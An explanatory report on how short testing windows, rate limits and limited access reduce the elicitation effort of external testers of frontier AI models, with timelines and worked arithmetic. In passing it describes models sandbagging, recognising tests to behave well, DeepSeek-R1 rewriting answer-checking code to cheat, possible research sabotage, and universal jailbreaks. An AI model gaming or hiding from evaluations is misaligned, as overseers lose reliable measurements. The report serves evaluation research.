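# How short testing windows and restricted access limit the elicitation effort of external AI testers

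## What is elicitation effort, and why should a test apply more of it than users will?

Before an AI company releases a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what such systems can do), its staff usually test it for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping a novice make a biological weapon, or carrying out long projects without supervision. Some companies also ask outside organisations to run their own tests. METR, a research non-profit, measures how well models work autonomously. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, and SecureBio concentrates on biological risks. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Few outside testers get access this early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that in December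 2025 most outside evaluators had only the same access as the public.

A low score in such a test is harder to interpret than a high one. A model that breaks into a practice network is clearly able to do so, but a model that fails to exploit a software flaw may lack the skill, or it may have refused the request, run out of its text allowance halfway through, met a broken tool, or needed a better prompt. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term false negative for a dangerous capability that a test misses. Thin testing can also produce false alarms, and the paper notes that more time and access reduce both errors. For a decision on release, though, the false negative is more worrying, because the company then ships the model with safeguards based on a score that is too low.

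### Elicitation and its three inputs

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full capability. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its glossary defines elicitation as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", along with its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its effects. The purpose is to measure accurately the full range that someone could likely attain. Testers are therefore looking for an upper limit, and an average user's experience of the model is a poor guide to it.

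The techniques are mostly ordinary. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompting the model to plan or split up a task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, using software that guides the model through repeated steps, and having copies of the model criticise one another's work. According to research that the Institute summarises, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. The gain will vary by task, and the Institute warns that methods transfer poorly between models. But if the range is even roughly right, a tester who skips this work may in effect report on a much smaller model than the one the company is about to release. When a test result falls below what the model can do because the tester applied too little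 effort, the model has been under-elicited.

Elicitation effort has three inputs.

Skilled labour comes first, since somebody has to write the prompts, build the software, read through the model's failed attempts and work out what went wrong. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, meaning that experienced people do it better and need time. An external tester's time depends on the testing window, the period between first access to the model and the date the findings are due.

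The computing power available to a tester limits how many attempts it can run and how long each can last. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists measures that developers report, including flexible limits on text length in cyber tests and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, running twenty attempts instead of one raises that chance from 5% to 64%.

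The remaining input, depth of access, is what the developer lets the tester see and change. It can partly substitute for the other two. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. A tester who can read them needs fewer samples for a stable estimate, which saves computation and time. But a backdoor, a behaviour that only a hidden trigger sets off, is very hard to find from the outside, even with extra information about the model. New forms of access also take time to learn and use, so extensive access may be largely wasted in a very short testing window.

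### Kinds of access

Researchers commonly sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. For example, a biologist might ask how to grow a pathogen and grade the answer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals and the ability to train it further on the tester's own data. The tester can then check, for example, how much probability the model gave to the correct answer when it printed a wrong one. White-box access covers everything in the model, including its activations (the numbers that pass through the network) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output). A tester could then change the activations mid-answer and see whether a suppressed skill appears. Brundage and colleagues report that most external evaluators have only black-box access, and that grey-box and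 white-box access remain highly limited.

These labels are coarse. Charnock and colleagues count a model without refusal training as a form of black-box access, since the tester still only sends text and reads text. Yet a tester with such a model and a tester with the public chatbot are in very different positions. The particular tools and restrictions often matter more than the level:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
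|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | A version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests | The ordinary model declines to write malware; the helpful-only model tries, and the tester can see how good the attempt is |
| Safety classifier | A separate filter that blocks dangerous inputs or outputs | A filter stops an answer about toxins, so the tester never learns whether the answer was correct |
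| Fine-tuning | Further training of a finished model on chosen data | A tester trains the model on solved hacking exercises and then sets it new ones |
| Scaffold | Software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps | A program lets the model run a command, read the error message and try again |
| Rate limit | A cap on the requests or tokens (short chunks of text) a tester may send in a given time | At 1,000 requests a day, a test that needs 20,000 requests takes 20 days |
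| Token budget | The amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write in one attempt | A model with a small budget stops halfway through a long task and scores zero |
| Checkpoint | A saved version of a model from a particular point in its training | Testers receive a version that the developer saved three weeks before training ended |

Testers can write their own scaffolds and, if they can pay for it, choose large token budgets. The developer controls nearly everything else in the table, so even an external tester with excellent staff may apply little elicitation effort in total.

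### What a pressure test has to do with it

Engineers have long faced a similar problem with tanks, since one that has never burst may be strong or may never have been put under much pressure. To find out, engineers run a proof test, in which they load an object beyond anything it should meet in service and check that it survives.

For pressure vessels such as boilers and gas tanks, the standard version is the hydrostatic test, in which the manufacturer fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure. *Directive 2014/68/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires a test pressure of at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure, or 1.25 times the pressure that corresponds to the heaviest load in service at the allowable pressure and temperature, whichever is greater. A vessel with a maximum allowable pressure of 10 bar must therefore hold at least 14.3 bar.

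The American rule adds a useful detail. As Engineers Edge's *Hydrostatic Pressure Tests ASME Pressure Vessels* summarises the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the formula is:

test pressure = 1.3 × maximum allowable working pressure × (permitted stress at test temperature ÷ permitted stress at design temperature)

The ratio accounts for metal generally being stronger cold than hot. A cold test is easier to pass for a vessel that will work at high temperature, so the engineer raises the test pressure to compensate. If the permitted stress is 20% higher at the test temperature, the 10-bar vessel has to hold 15.6 bar.

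In a test of an AI model, elicitation effort corresponds to the pressure, and the appearance of a dangerous capability corresponds to the leak. If testers work harder on a model than any user or attacker later will, and still find no dangerous capability, the result leaves some room for error. About the same effort leaves no room for error, and with less, the model faces its more demanding test only after release, when people use it. The overload margin is the effort applied in a test minus the effort expected in use, so it is negative when the test applied less. Even the Code of Practice is modest by this standard, because its minimum is for developers to match the elicitation of the relevant misusers, which corresponds to a test factor of 1.0.

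The temperature correction also has a counterpart in AI testing. A model that refuses dangerous requests and sits behind a filter is like the cold vessel, because the test conditions produce a better result than harsher service would. An attacker may find a way around the refusals. A tester who cannot remove them would need to correct for that, but has no equivalent of the table of permitted stresses to supply the ratio.

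### Where the analogy is weak

Elicitation effort has no common unit, so it is harder to compare than pressure, where 14.3 bar is clearly more than 10 bar. Testers might put in more skilled hours than any criminal group and still be unable to fine-tune the model, which a group with a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could do. If the capability appears only after fine-tuning, the extra hours do not help. Pressure engineers face a version of this difficulty, since the European Union's directive also requires designers to consider temperature, wind, earthquakes, corrosion and fatigue. Where a manufacturer validates a design by experiment, the directive calls for separate tests of fatigue and, where necessary, corrosion. AI testers could likewise state a separate margin for each input, such as skilled hours or fine-tuning access, although this would be less convenient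 than a single number.

A more serious weakness of the pressure-vessel comparison is that users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. A vessel's maximum allowable pressure is part of its specification, and the directive requires manufacturers with pressure-limiting devices to keep any momentary surge to 10% of that figure. Developers can cap requests and ban accounts, but they cannot cap their users' ingenuity. Users share prompts and build better scaffolds, and a software company with no ill intent may spend months tuning a model for its product. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, concedes that a developer probably cannot assemble a test team that stands in for the whole machine-learning research community. It recommends forecasting improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance.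 That is sensible while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do neither to their copies, even if a repeat test reveals a new danger.

Engineers can also calculate how a given steel will behave between 10 and 14.3 bar. But there is no settled theory of how an AI system's measured capability rises with elicitation effort. It may rise gradually, or it may jump when somebody finds the right scaffold, so it is too early to set an AI equivalent of the 1.43 ratio.

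Finally, a model, unlike steel, might recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The essay on the Alignment Forum accordingly separates "human-bounding" elicitation, in which testers stand in for people who would misuse a model, from attempts to bound what the model itself might do once it is in use. The proof test is a guide to human-bounding elicitation but a much weaker one for sandbagging, where more hours of ordinary prompting may achieve little.

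### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The overload margin compares the tester with users and attackers. For human-bounding elicitation, the essay argues that this margin depends mainly on labour and skills. It imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and would probably each be more skilled. The contractors can also read about any better technique the open-source community publishes, so they keep their lead. The argument works for a developer's own team, because the company can give it as much computation and access as it chooses. An external team of the same size might have to work under a rate limit with a model that refuses its questions, and its advantage in labour would then help much less.

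Whether a test applies enough effort also depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute says that malicious actors differ in technical ability, subject knowledge and the computing power available to them. The same test may therefore apply more effort than an amateur would but less than an organised group. It would help if testers said which attacker they meant to exceed, and the glossary of the Code of Practice could serve as a model. In defining outside threats to an AI company's security, it describes a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

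Comparing the external tester with the developer instead shows how far an outside result can serve as a check on the company's own claims. Developers hold the weights and every checkpoint, and they employ the people who trained the model, so outsiders are probably at a disadvantage. The overload margin can still be positive, because a tester who does much less than the developer may do more than any plausible attacker. It can also be negative when the tester matches the developer. An external team could spend as many hours as the company and reach the same reassuring score, but users could then apply much more effort than either in the year after release.

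## How much time have external testers had before a release?

When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that covers the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards and describes any outside tests. Developers often leave out when those tests began and ended. In tests since late 2024 with known dates, external testers have mostly had between three working days and three weeks.

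*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, lists testing durations from system cards and METR's reports for models from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026). The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked it and made corrections. The post advises readers who need verified figures to check the original sources, so entries that rest on this list alone are provisional.

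The evidence is better for a few models. SecureBio gave the dates of its access in its report on GPT-5.5 (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a start date for one group of testers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Future of Life Institute recorded the day the UK's AI Security Institute got access, and Charnock and colleagues reported how long that access lasted.

| Model and release | External tester | Time reported | Source |
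|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began in August 2022; length of access not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Outside experts | Early March to late June 2024, so about 2.5 months before launch | miclchen |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (o1-mini from 28 August) | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | miclchen |
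| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of work | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September; less than a week to test | Future of Life Institute; Charnock and colleagues |
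| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | Apollo Research | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Access from 4 November, preliminary findings on 14 November; two weeks of work | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | miclchen |
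| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | Access from 24 January; end not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6, limited preview 26 June 2026, general release 9 July | Four private firms, testing safeguards | From 3 June, for more than a month | OpenAI |
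| GPT-5.6, as above | METR, SecureBio, Apollo Research, Irregular (a security company), UK AI Security Institute | No duration in the system card | OpenAI |

Some companies have reported longer windows in private surveys. The Future of Life Institute asked developers for the longest continuous access that any external tester had before a release. OpenAI reported more than two and at most three weeks for GPT-5, which fits METR's account. Google reported between three and five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI claimed more than five weeks for Grok 4. These are self-reported maximums, and outsiders cannot ask Google's or xAI's testers to confirm them because neither company named its testers. The Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

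### Days of access and days of work

The time between first access and release is the longest a tester could have had, and the useful time is shorter. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. That window contains 20 weekdays, which matches the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. But METR delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after only 16 weekdays. The earlier date is the better end point because findings that arrive on the day of the launch can hardly affect the decision to launch.

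It can also be unclear whether a testing window is given in working days or calendar days. The o3 system card gives 15 days for work that METR described as three weeks. Both can be right if OpenAI counted working days, but a reader who assumed calendar days would underestimate the window by almost a third. SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5 included only six weekdays. The UK institute got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a Monday, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday.

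Testers also lose part of any window to connecting their software to the developer's system, finding out why runs fail, and writing up their findings in time for the company to read them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Claude Opus 4.5. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, that week included at least two or three days of red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged that it gave testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice".

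The length of a testing window gives only a rough idea of how much skilled labour a test received, because the number of testers matters too. miclchen reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, but adds that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and therefore not an independent tester. A team of that size can do a lot in a short window if the work is easy to divide, such as reading hundreds of transcripts. Working out why a scaffold keeps crashing mostly can't be divided this way, because each attempted repair depends on the result of the last one.

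For some risks, external tests may need to finish before a developer's own staff start using a model widely, not just before its public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders completed their safety tests of GPT-5 after its staff were already using the model widely. xAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said that their external tests came first. A test that finishes a week before public release may be too late to prevent harm inside the company, such as a model sabotaging research. Internal use also shows that a working version exists for some time before outsiders finish testing it. During the internal testing period for GPT-5.6, active OpenAI researchers used on average more than twice as much model output per day as at the peak for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Testing windows are therefore short partly because of when developers choose to give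 outsiders access.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

The clearest case of a tester running out of time comes from February 2026. Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January and a second one two days later. It released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint, although Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter. Apollo then decided to give no formal assessment "at this stage".

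According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, the reason was that Apollo would have needed further experiments and expected them to take a significant amount of time to develop. So Apollo lacked suitable tests as well as time, and an extra week with its existing tests might not have changed its decision.

A likely explanation is that the model could tell it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo had raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have reflected awareness of the test. Anthropic devotes a section of the Opus 4.6 system card (2026) to suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, and to estimating how often it had this awareness without expressing it. If a model behaves well because it recognises the standard scenarios, testers need scenarios it does not recognise, and writing these takes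 longer than running them.

Other testers did produce results in the same period. The UK institute had three working days and its US counterpart had a week, and Anthropic reports on the work of both. An organisation with a finished set of tests can run them on a new model quickly, and it can learn something if the tests still suit the model. Apollo seems to have concluded that it would not learn enough from its own tests. Its decision to decline is not evidence that Opus 4.6 is either dangerous or safe. Declining was probably more useful to readers than a hurried page of reassuring scores, because it let them see that an assessment was missing.

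Anthropic's own staff may have been short of time too. One section of the card has the heading "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

### Early checkpoints and the released model

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days. The UK institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 for its willingness to sabotage safety research. SecureBio's access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 ended on 9 April 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated 23 April, which left two weeks for further changes.

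The effect of testing an early snapshot depends on how much it differs from the released model. Anthropic itself tested multiple snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, including helpful-only ones, and found that some did better in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while others did better in cyber or autonomy tests. It therefore counted the best score that any snapshot achieved in each area. An external tester with a single early snapshot cannot do this. If that snapshot is relatively weak at hacking, the tester may understate the released model's cyber capability. The tester can also overstate a capability if later training makes the model worse at it.

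Access to several versions reduces the problem. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers of GPT-5 received the final launch candidates as well as early checkpoints. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. SecureBio worked with several versions of Sol, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results for one that SecureBio understood to be representative of the launch candidate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, and Anthropic's staff tried to reproduce them and compared the results for the snapshots and the final model. This is sensible, but it means that the developer carries out the last step of an independent test.

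A model's safeguards can also change late. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards that works across many different requests. OpenAI then updated the safeguards. According to the blogger eido-askayo (2026), who summarises the company's account, the institute could not verify the final configuration that customers received.

Testers who start on an early version of a model get more time than those who wait for the final one, but the early version may soon be out of date. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change considerably within a window of 20 business days. Testers can get some of both advantages if they build and debug their tests on an early checkpoint and keep a few days at the end to repeat the main ones on the final model. This only works if the developer settles on a final model a few days before the launch.

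### Limited previews as extra time

A developer can also lengthen the window by releasing a model to a small group first. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to selected partners only. The US government had requested this limited release, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and OpenAI shared the list of participants with the government. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days later.

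The preview gave testers of the safeguards substantially more time. Four private red-teaming firms had started on 3 June, so they had 23 days before the preview and 36 before general release. They also had unusually good access, including the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and immediate feedback from the safety classifiers. OpenAI says that it fixed everything these firms found before the launch. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expects that further work would reveal similar ones. The additional weeks let OpenAI fix individual vulnerabilities, but the institute apparently kept finding more.

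It is harder to show that the preview helped anyone measure the model's capabilities. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is dated 26 June, the day the preview began, so the extra 13 days came too late for it. SecureBio, Irregular and the UK institute also tested capabilities, but without their testing dates, it is unclear whether they used the extra time.

Most of the preview partners had a different job from external testers. OpenAI wanted to know whether legitimate users could still do their normal work under the stricter safeguards, and said the partners' feedback would help it reduce unnecessary blocks. Nearly 200 early-access partners had already given feedback on GPT-5.5 before its release. Such trials may well reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, but a company that uses a model to write software has little reason to test whether the model can help with a biological weapon.

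A preview has an advantage over an immediate general release because the developer knows who has the model and can withdraw it from a short list of customers. OpenAI still opposes government-requested previews as a long-term default, because they keep its best tools from users and from people who defend computer networks. That objection is fair, especially when the preview adds little testing, but it would be weaker if external testers had a defined role in the preview and the developer waited for their results.

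### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved in the work described it as less thorough and complained of insufficient resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which covers the same report, says some testers got less than a week and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The sources attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

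OpenAI defended its speed by pointing to efficiency gains from automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had criticised testing checkpoints instead of finished models, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final versions.

The reply on automation is partly convincing. A company can now run thousands of standard questions in hours, so that part of a test need not take months. Automation helps less when a tester has to invent a new experiment, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. The claim about checkpoints is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic found that snapshots differ in their strengths, which is some evidence against the claim, but those snapshots came from various points in training, and two versions from the last few days may be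 almost the same.

The six months reported for GPT-4 covers a whole testing programme, while the few days reported for o3 describes individual testers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The six-month figure is consistent with OpenAI starting to recruit outside experts about seven months before GPT-4's launch, but nobody has published how long any one expert had access. METR had about three weeks with o3, so not every tester was limited to the shortest windows in the Financial Times report. The work may also have differed, because OpenAI asked its GPT-4 experts to probe the model, attack it and give general feedback, which is a looser task than running a prepared set of tests against a deadline.

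### Has the time become shorter?

Testing time seems to have fallen between GPT-4 and late 2024, though by an unknown amount. The only evidence for long windows comes from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and in both cases the dates cover a programme with many participants. The GPT-4o programme continued for about six weeks after the launch.

Testing windows have not shortened steadily since then. METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, about three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its windows grew longer during 2025 and then somewhat shorter. The UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Its US counterpart had a week on two occasions. With so few cases, one hurried launch can create or remove an apparent trend.

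The pattern is also uncertain because developers and testers disclose only some testing windows. miclchen included only models with a published duration and warns that they may not represent the industry. The missing windows could be shorter, if developers prefer to publish figures that look good, or longer, if testers mention time mainly when they have had too little. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published a start date for the firms that had more than a month, but no duration for the five organisations that tested capabilities or alignment. The published figure alone could wrongly suggest that external testers in general were getting much more time than before.

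The comparison also stops in mid-2026 and leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, whose testing windows may differ. In its Opus 5 system card (2026), Anthropic again reports cyber tests by the UK institute, so at least that relationship has continued.

The same number of days may not always give the same coverage. Experienced testers get more done in a week than they used to because they reuse tests and software from earlier models, as OpenAI says of its red-teaming firms. But the tasks have also become longer. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol ran searches for software flaws that lasted several days. An external tester with one week could fit in only one or two such searches in a row, and would need enough computation and a high enough rate limit to run more in parallel.

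## How do short windows and rate limits lower a measured result?

Short testing windows and rate limits both reduce the work an external tester can do. A short window leaves people too little time to find out why the model failed and try again, while a low rate limit restricts the model to a few attempts, or to short ones, even if there are enough people. When testers face both limits, each makes the other worse. For example, if a rate limit means that one round of results takes four days to arrive, a one-week window leaves almost no time to act on them.

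### The steps of a test

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model can break into computer systems without human help. A common method is to give the model capture-the-flag challenges, in which it has to exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

The tester begins by connecting its scaffold to the developer's system and checking that the model can use the tools. A mistake at this stage can ruin the result. In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies what AI can do in cyberattacks, entered several agents (models that use tools to work through a task in repeated steps) in a hacking contest called Cyber Apocalypse. Its best agent solved 5 of 62 challenges, while another AI team's agent solved 20. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that Palisade had not designed its software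 to interact with external machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. The score of 5 therefore reflects the limits of the software more than those of the model.

A first pass over the tasks then gives the tester a baseline, which is needed to tell whether a later change to the prompt helped. In its protocol for elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute (AISI) asks its researchers to establish a baseline and run a small pilot study. The pilot exposes broken tools before they spoil many runs.

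After the first pass, someone has to read the transcripts of the failed attempts, which is slow but can change how a score should be interpreted. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control systems. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the exercise, so its failure does not necessarily show that it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

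Testers also need to read the transcripts of successful runs, because the agent might have cheated. When METR tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025, it used another model to flag possible cheating, such as rewriting the code that checks the answer. METR's staff then inspected the most suspicious transcripts by hand and found 15 cheating attempts, all by DeepSeek-R1-0528.

The tester can now fix what went wrong. AISI's checklist covers fixing egregious failures, giving the model suitable tools and trying every prompting technique that could improve its performance. A contestant in another Palisade event described changing his prompts to stop the model from guessing the flag from its likely meaning, to make it inspect the task before choosing a strategy, and to steer it towards tools that were easier for it to use. Such fixes are hard to think of in advance because each one corrects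 a habit that somebody has seen in the transcripts.

Then the tester reruns the tasks, reads the new failures and makes further repairs. Several rounds are normal, since fixing one fault often exposes another. For the final measurement, the tester needs tasks that were not used in the repairs, because a scaffold tuned to particular tasks will score higher on those tasks than on new ones. The tester runs the final version several times to get stable statistics, then writes up the findings.

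The table divides two testing windows among these steps. The day counts are invented for illustration, and a real team would overlap some of the work.

| Step | Window of 20 working days | Window of 5 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the scaffold and run a pilot | 2 days | 1 day |
| First pass over all tasks | 2 days | 2 days |
| Read failures, repair the scaffold, rerun | 9 days, enough for about three rounds | 1 day, enough to fix a crash |
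| Repeat the final version for statistics | 4 days | None |
| Write up | 3 days | 1 day |

The one-week tester still produces a score, but it is close to the baseline. Charnock and colleagues similarly write that testers with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt existing ones, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. They are left mostly with basic prompting and existing tools, which can reveal obvious problems and give a rough idea of what the model can do.

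Testers can do some of the work in advance by debugging their scaffold on an older model. This should catch broken tools, but it cannot show how the new model tends to behave. They can also narrow the test. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice published by the French national institute for AI evaluation for testers with limited time, computation and access. The institute advises testers to establish first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper where they find a signal. That seems the best use of a short window, but a light test will miss a capability that appears only after a lot of elicitation, and the tester would then turn to something else.

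### Rate-limit arithmetic

A rate limit restricts how much testing fits into a given number of days. For example, a test with 200 tasks, five attempts at each task and a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt needs 2 billion tokens if every attempt uses its whole budget. At 200,000 tokens a minute, that takes 10,000 minutes, or 6.9 days of continuous running. A tester with one week could run one version of its scaffold once, with no capacity left to try a second. With a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, the same test would take 27.8 days.

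The rate limit in this example is hypothetical, but the size of the test is realistic. METR ran each of the DeepSeek and Qwen models it tested on 131 tasks, eight times per task, for a total of 1,048 runs per model. Four of the models had 2 million tokens per run, and the two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, had 8 million. Recent cyber tests have even larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used AISI data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

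The time that each test needs is:

days = tasks × attempts × token budget ÷ (tokens per minute × 1,440)

| Test | Runs | Token budget per run | Maximum tokens | Days at 200,000 tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, one attempt per task | 200 | 2 million | 0.4 billion | 1.4 |
| Example, five attempts per task | 1,000 | 2 million | 2 billion | 6.9 |
| Example with a larger budget | 1,000 | 8 million | 8 billion | 27.8 |
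| METR's test of DeepSeek-R1 | 1,048 | 8 million | 8.4 billion | 29.1 |
| Cyber tasks in McFadyen and colleagues | 355 | 50 million | 17.8 billion | 61.6 |

These are upper limits, because a run that ends early, with or without the answer, uses only part of its budget. But to be sure of completing the cyber tasks within seven days, a tester would still need almost nine times the rate in the example.

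Money is a much smaller obstacle for a test of this kind. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 355 runs would cost about $3,550. Newer models may cost more, and a full programme needs many such tests. But an organisation that can easily afford the tokens may still be unable to use them before its findings are due.

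A single long attempt can also use up much of a testing window. Epoch AI, a research group, asks models to rebuild existing computer programs from scratch. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this task and made progress that earlier models could not. At the rate in the example, an attempt using 1 billion tokens would take three and a half days.

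A tester who reaches the limit has to cut tasks, tokens or attempts. Running fewer tasks narrows coverage, and a smaller token budget stops the longest attempts before they finish. Running fewer attempts weakens the statistics, which is why Charnock and colleagues warn that rate limits on a public model may prevent testers from reaching statistically significant results.

### What ten attempts can show

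AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview illustrate the statistical problem with running few attempts. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of the same model, which AISI received later, succeeded in 6 of 10.

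Although the second checkpoint succeeded twice as often, ten attempts with each are too few to show that it is more capable. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from about 11% to 60% for the first checkpoint and from about 31% to 83% for the second (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). If the two checkpoints were equally capable, and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded as they did here, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 30% from a true rate of 60%, a tester would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, so at 200,000 tokens a minute, 42 attempts could take more than two weeks for each checkpoint.

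AISI had other reasons to think the newer checkpoint was stronger, since it also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting partial progress also helps, because the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the first checkpoint, uses more of the information in each attempt than a pass or fail. This average may be less useful for a release decision if the danger lies mainly in completing the attack.

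A small sample makes an average score less certain, and the error can go either way. But when a tester wants to know whether a model can do a task at all, too few attempts make the result systematically too low. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if at least two independent attempts succeed, so that one lucky success is not enough. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt meets this standard 93% of the time in twenty attempts, but only 26% of the time in five. With five attempts, the tester would usually report that the model can't do the task.

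A few failed attempts with no successes are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails all five attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%. Either rate would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

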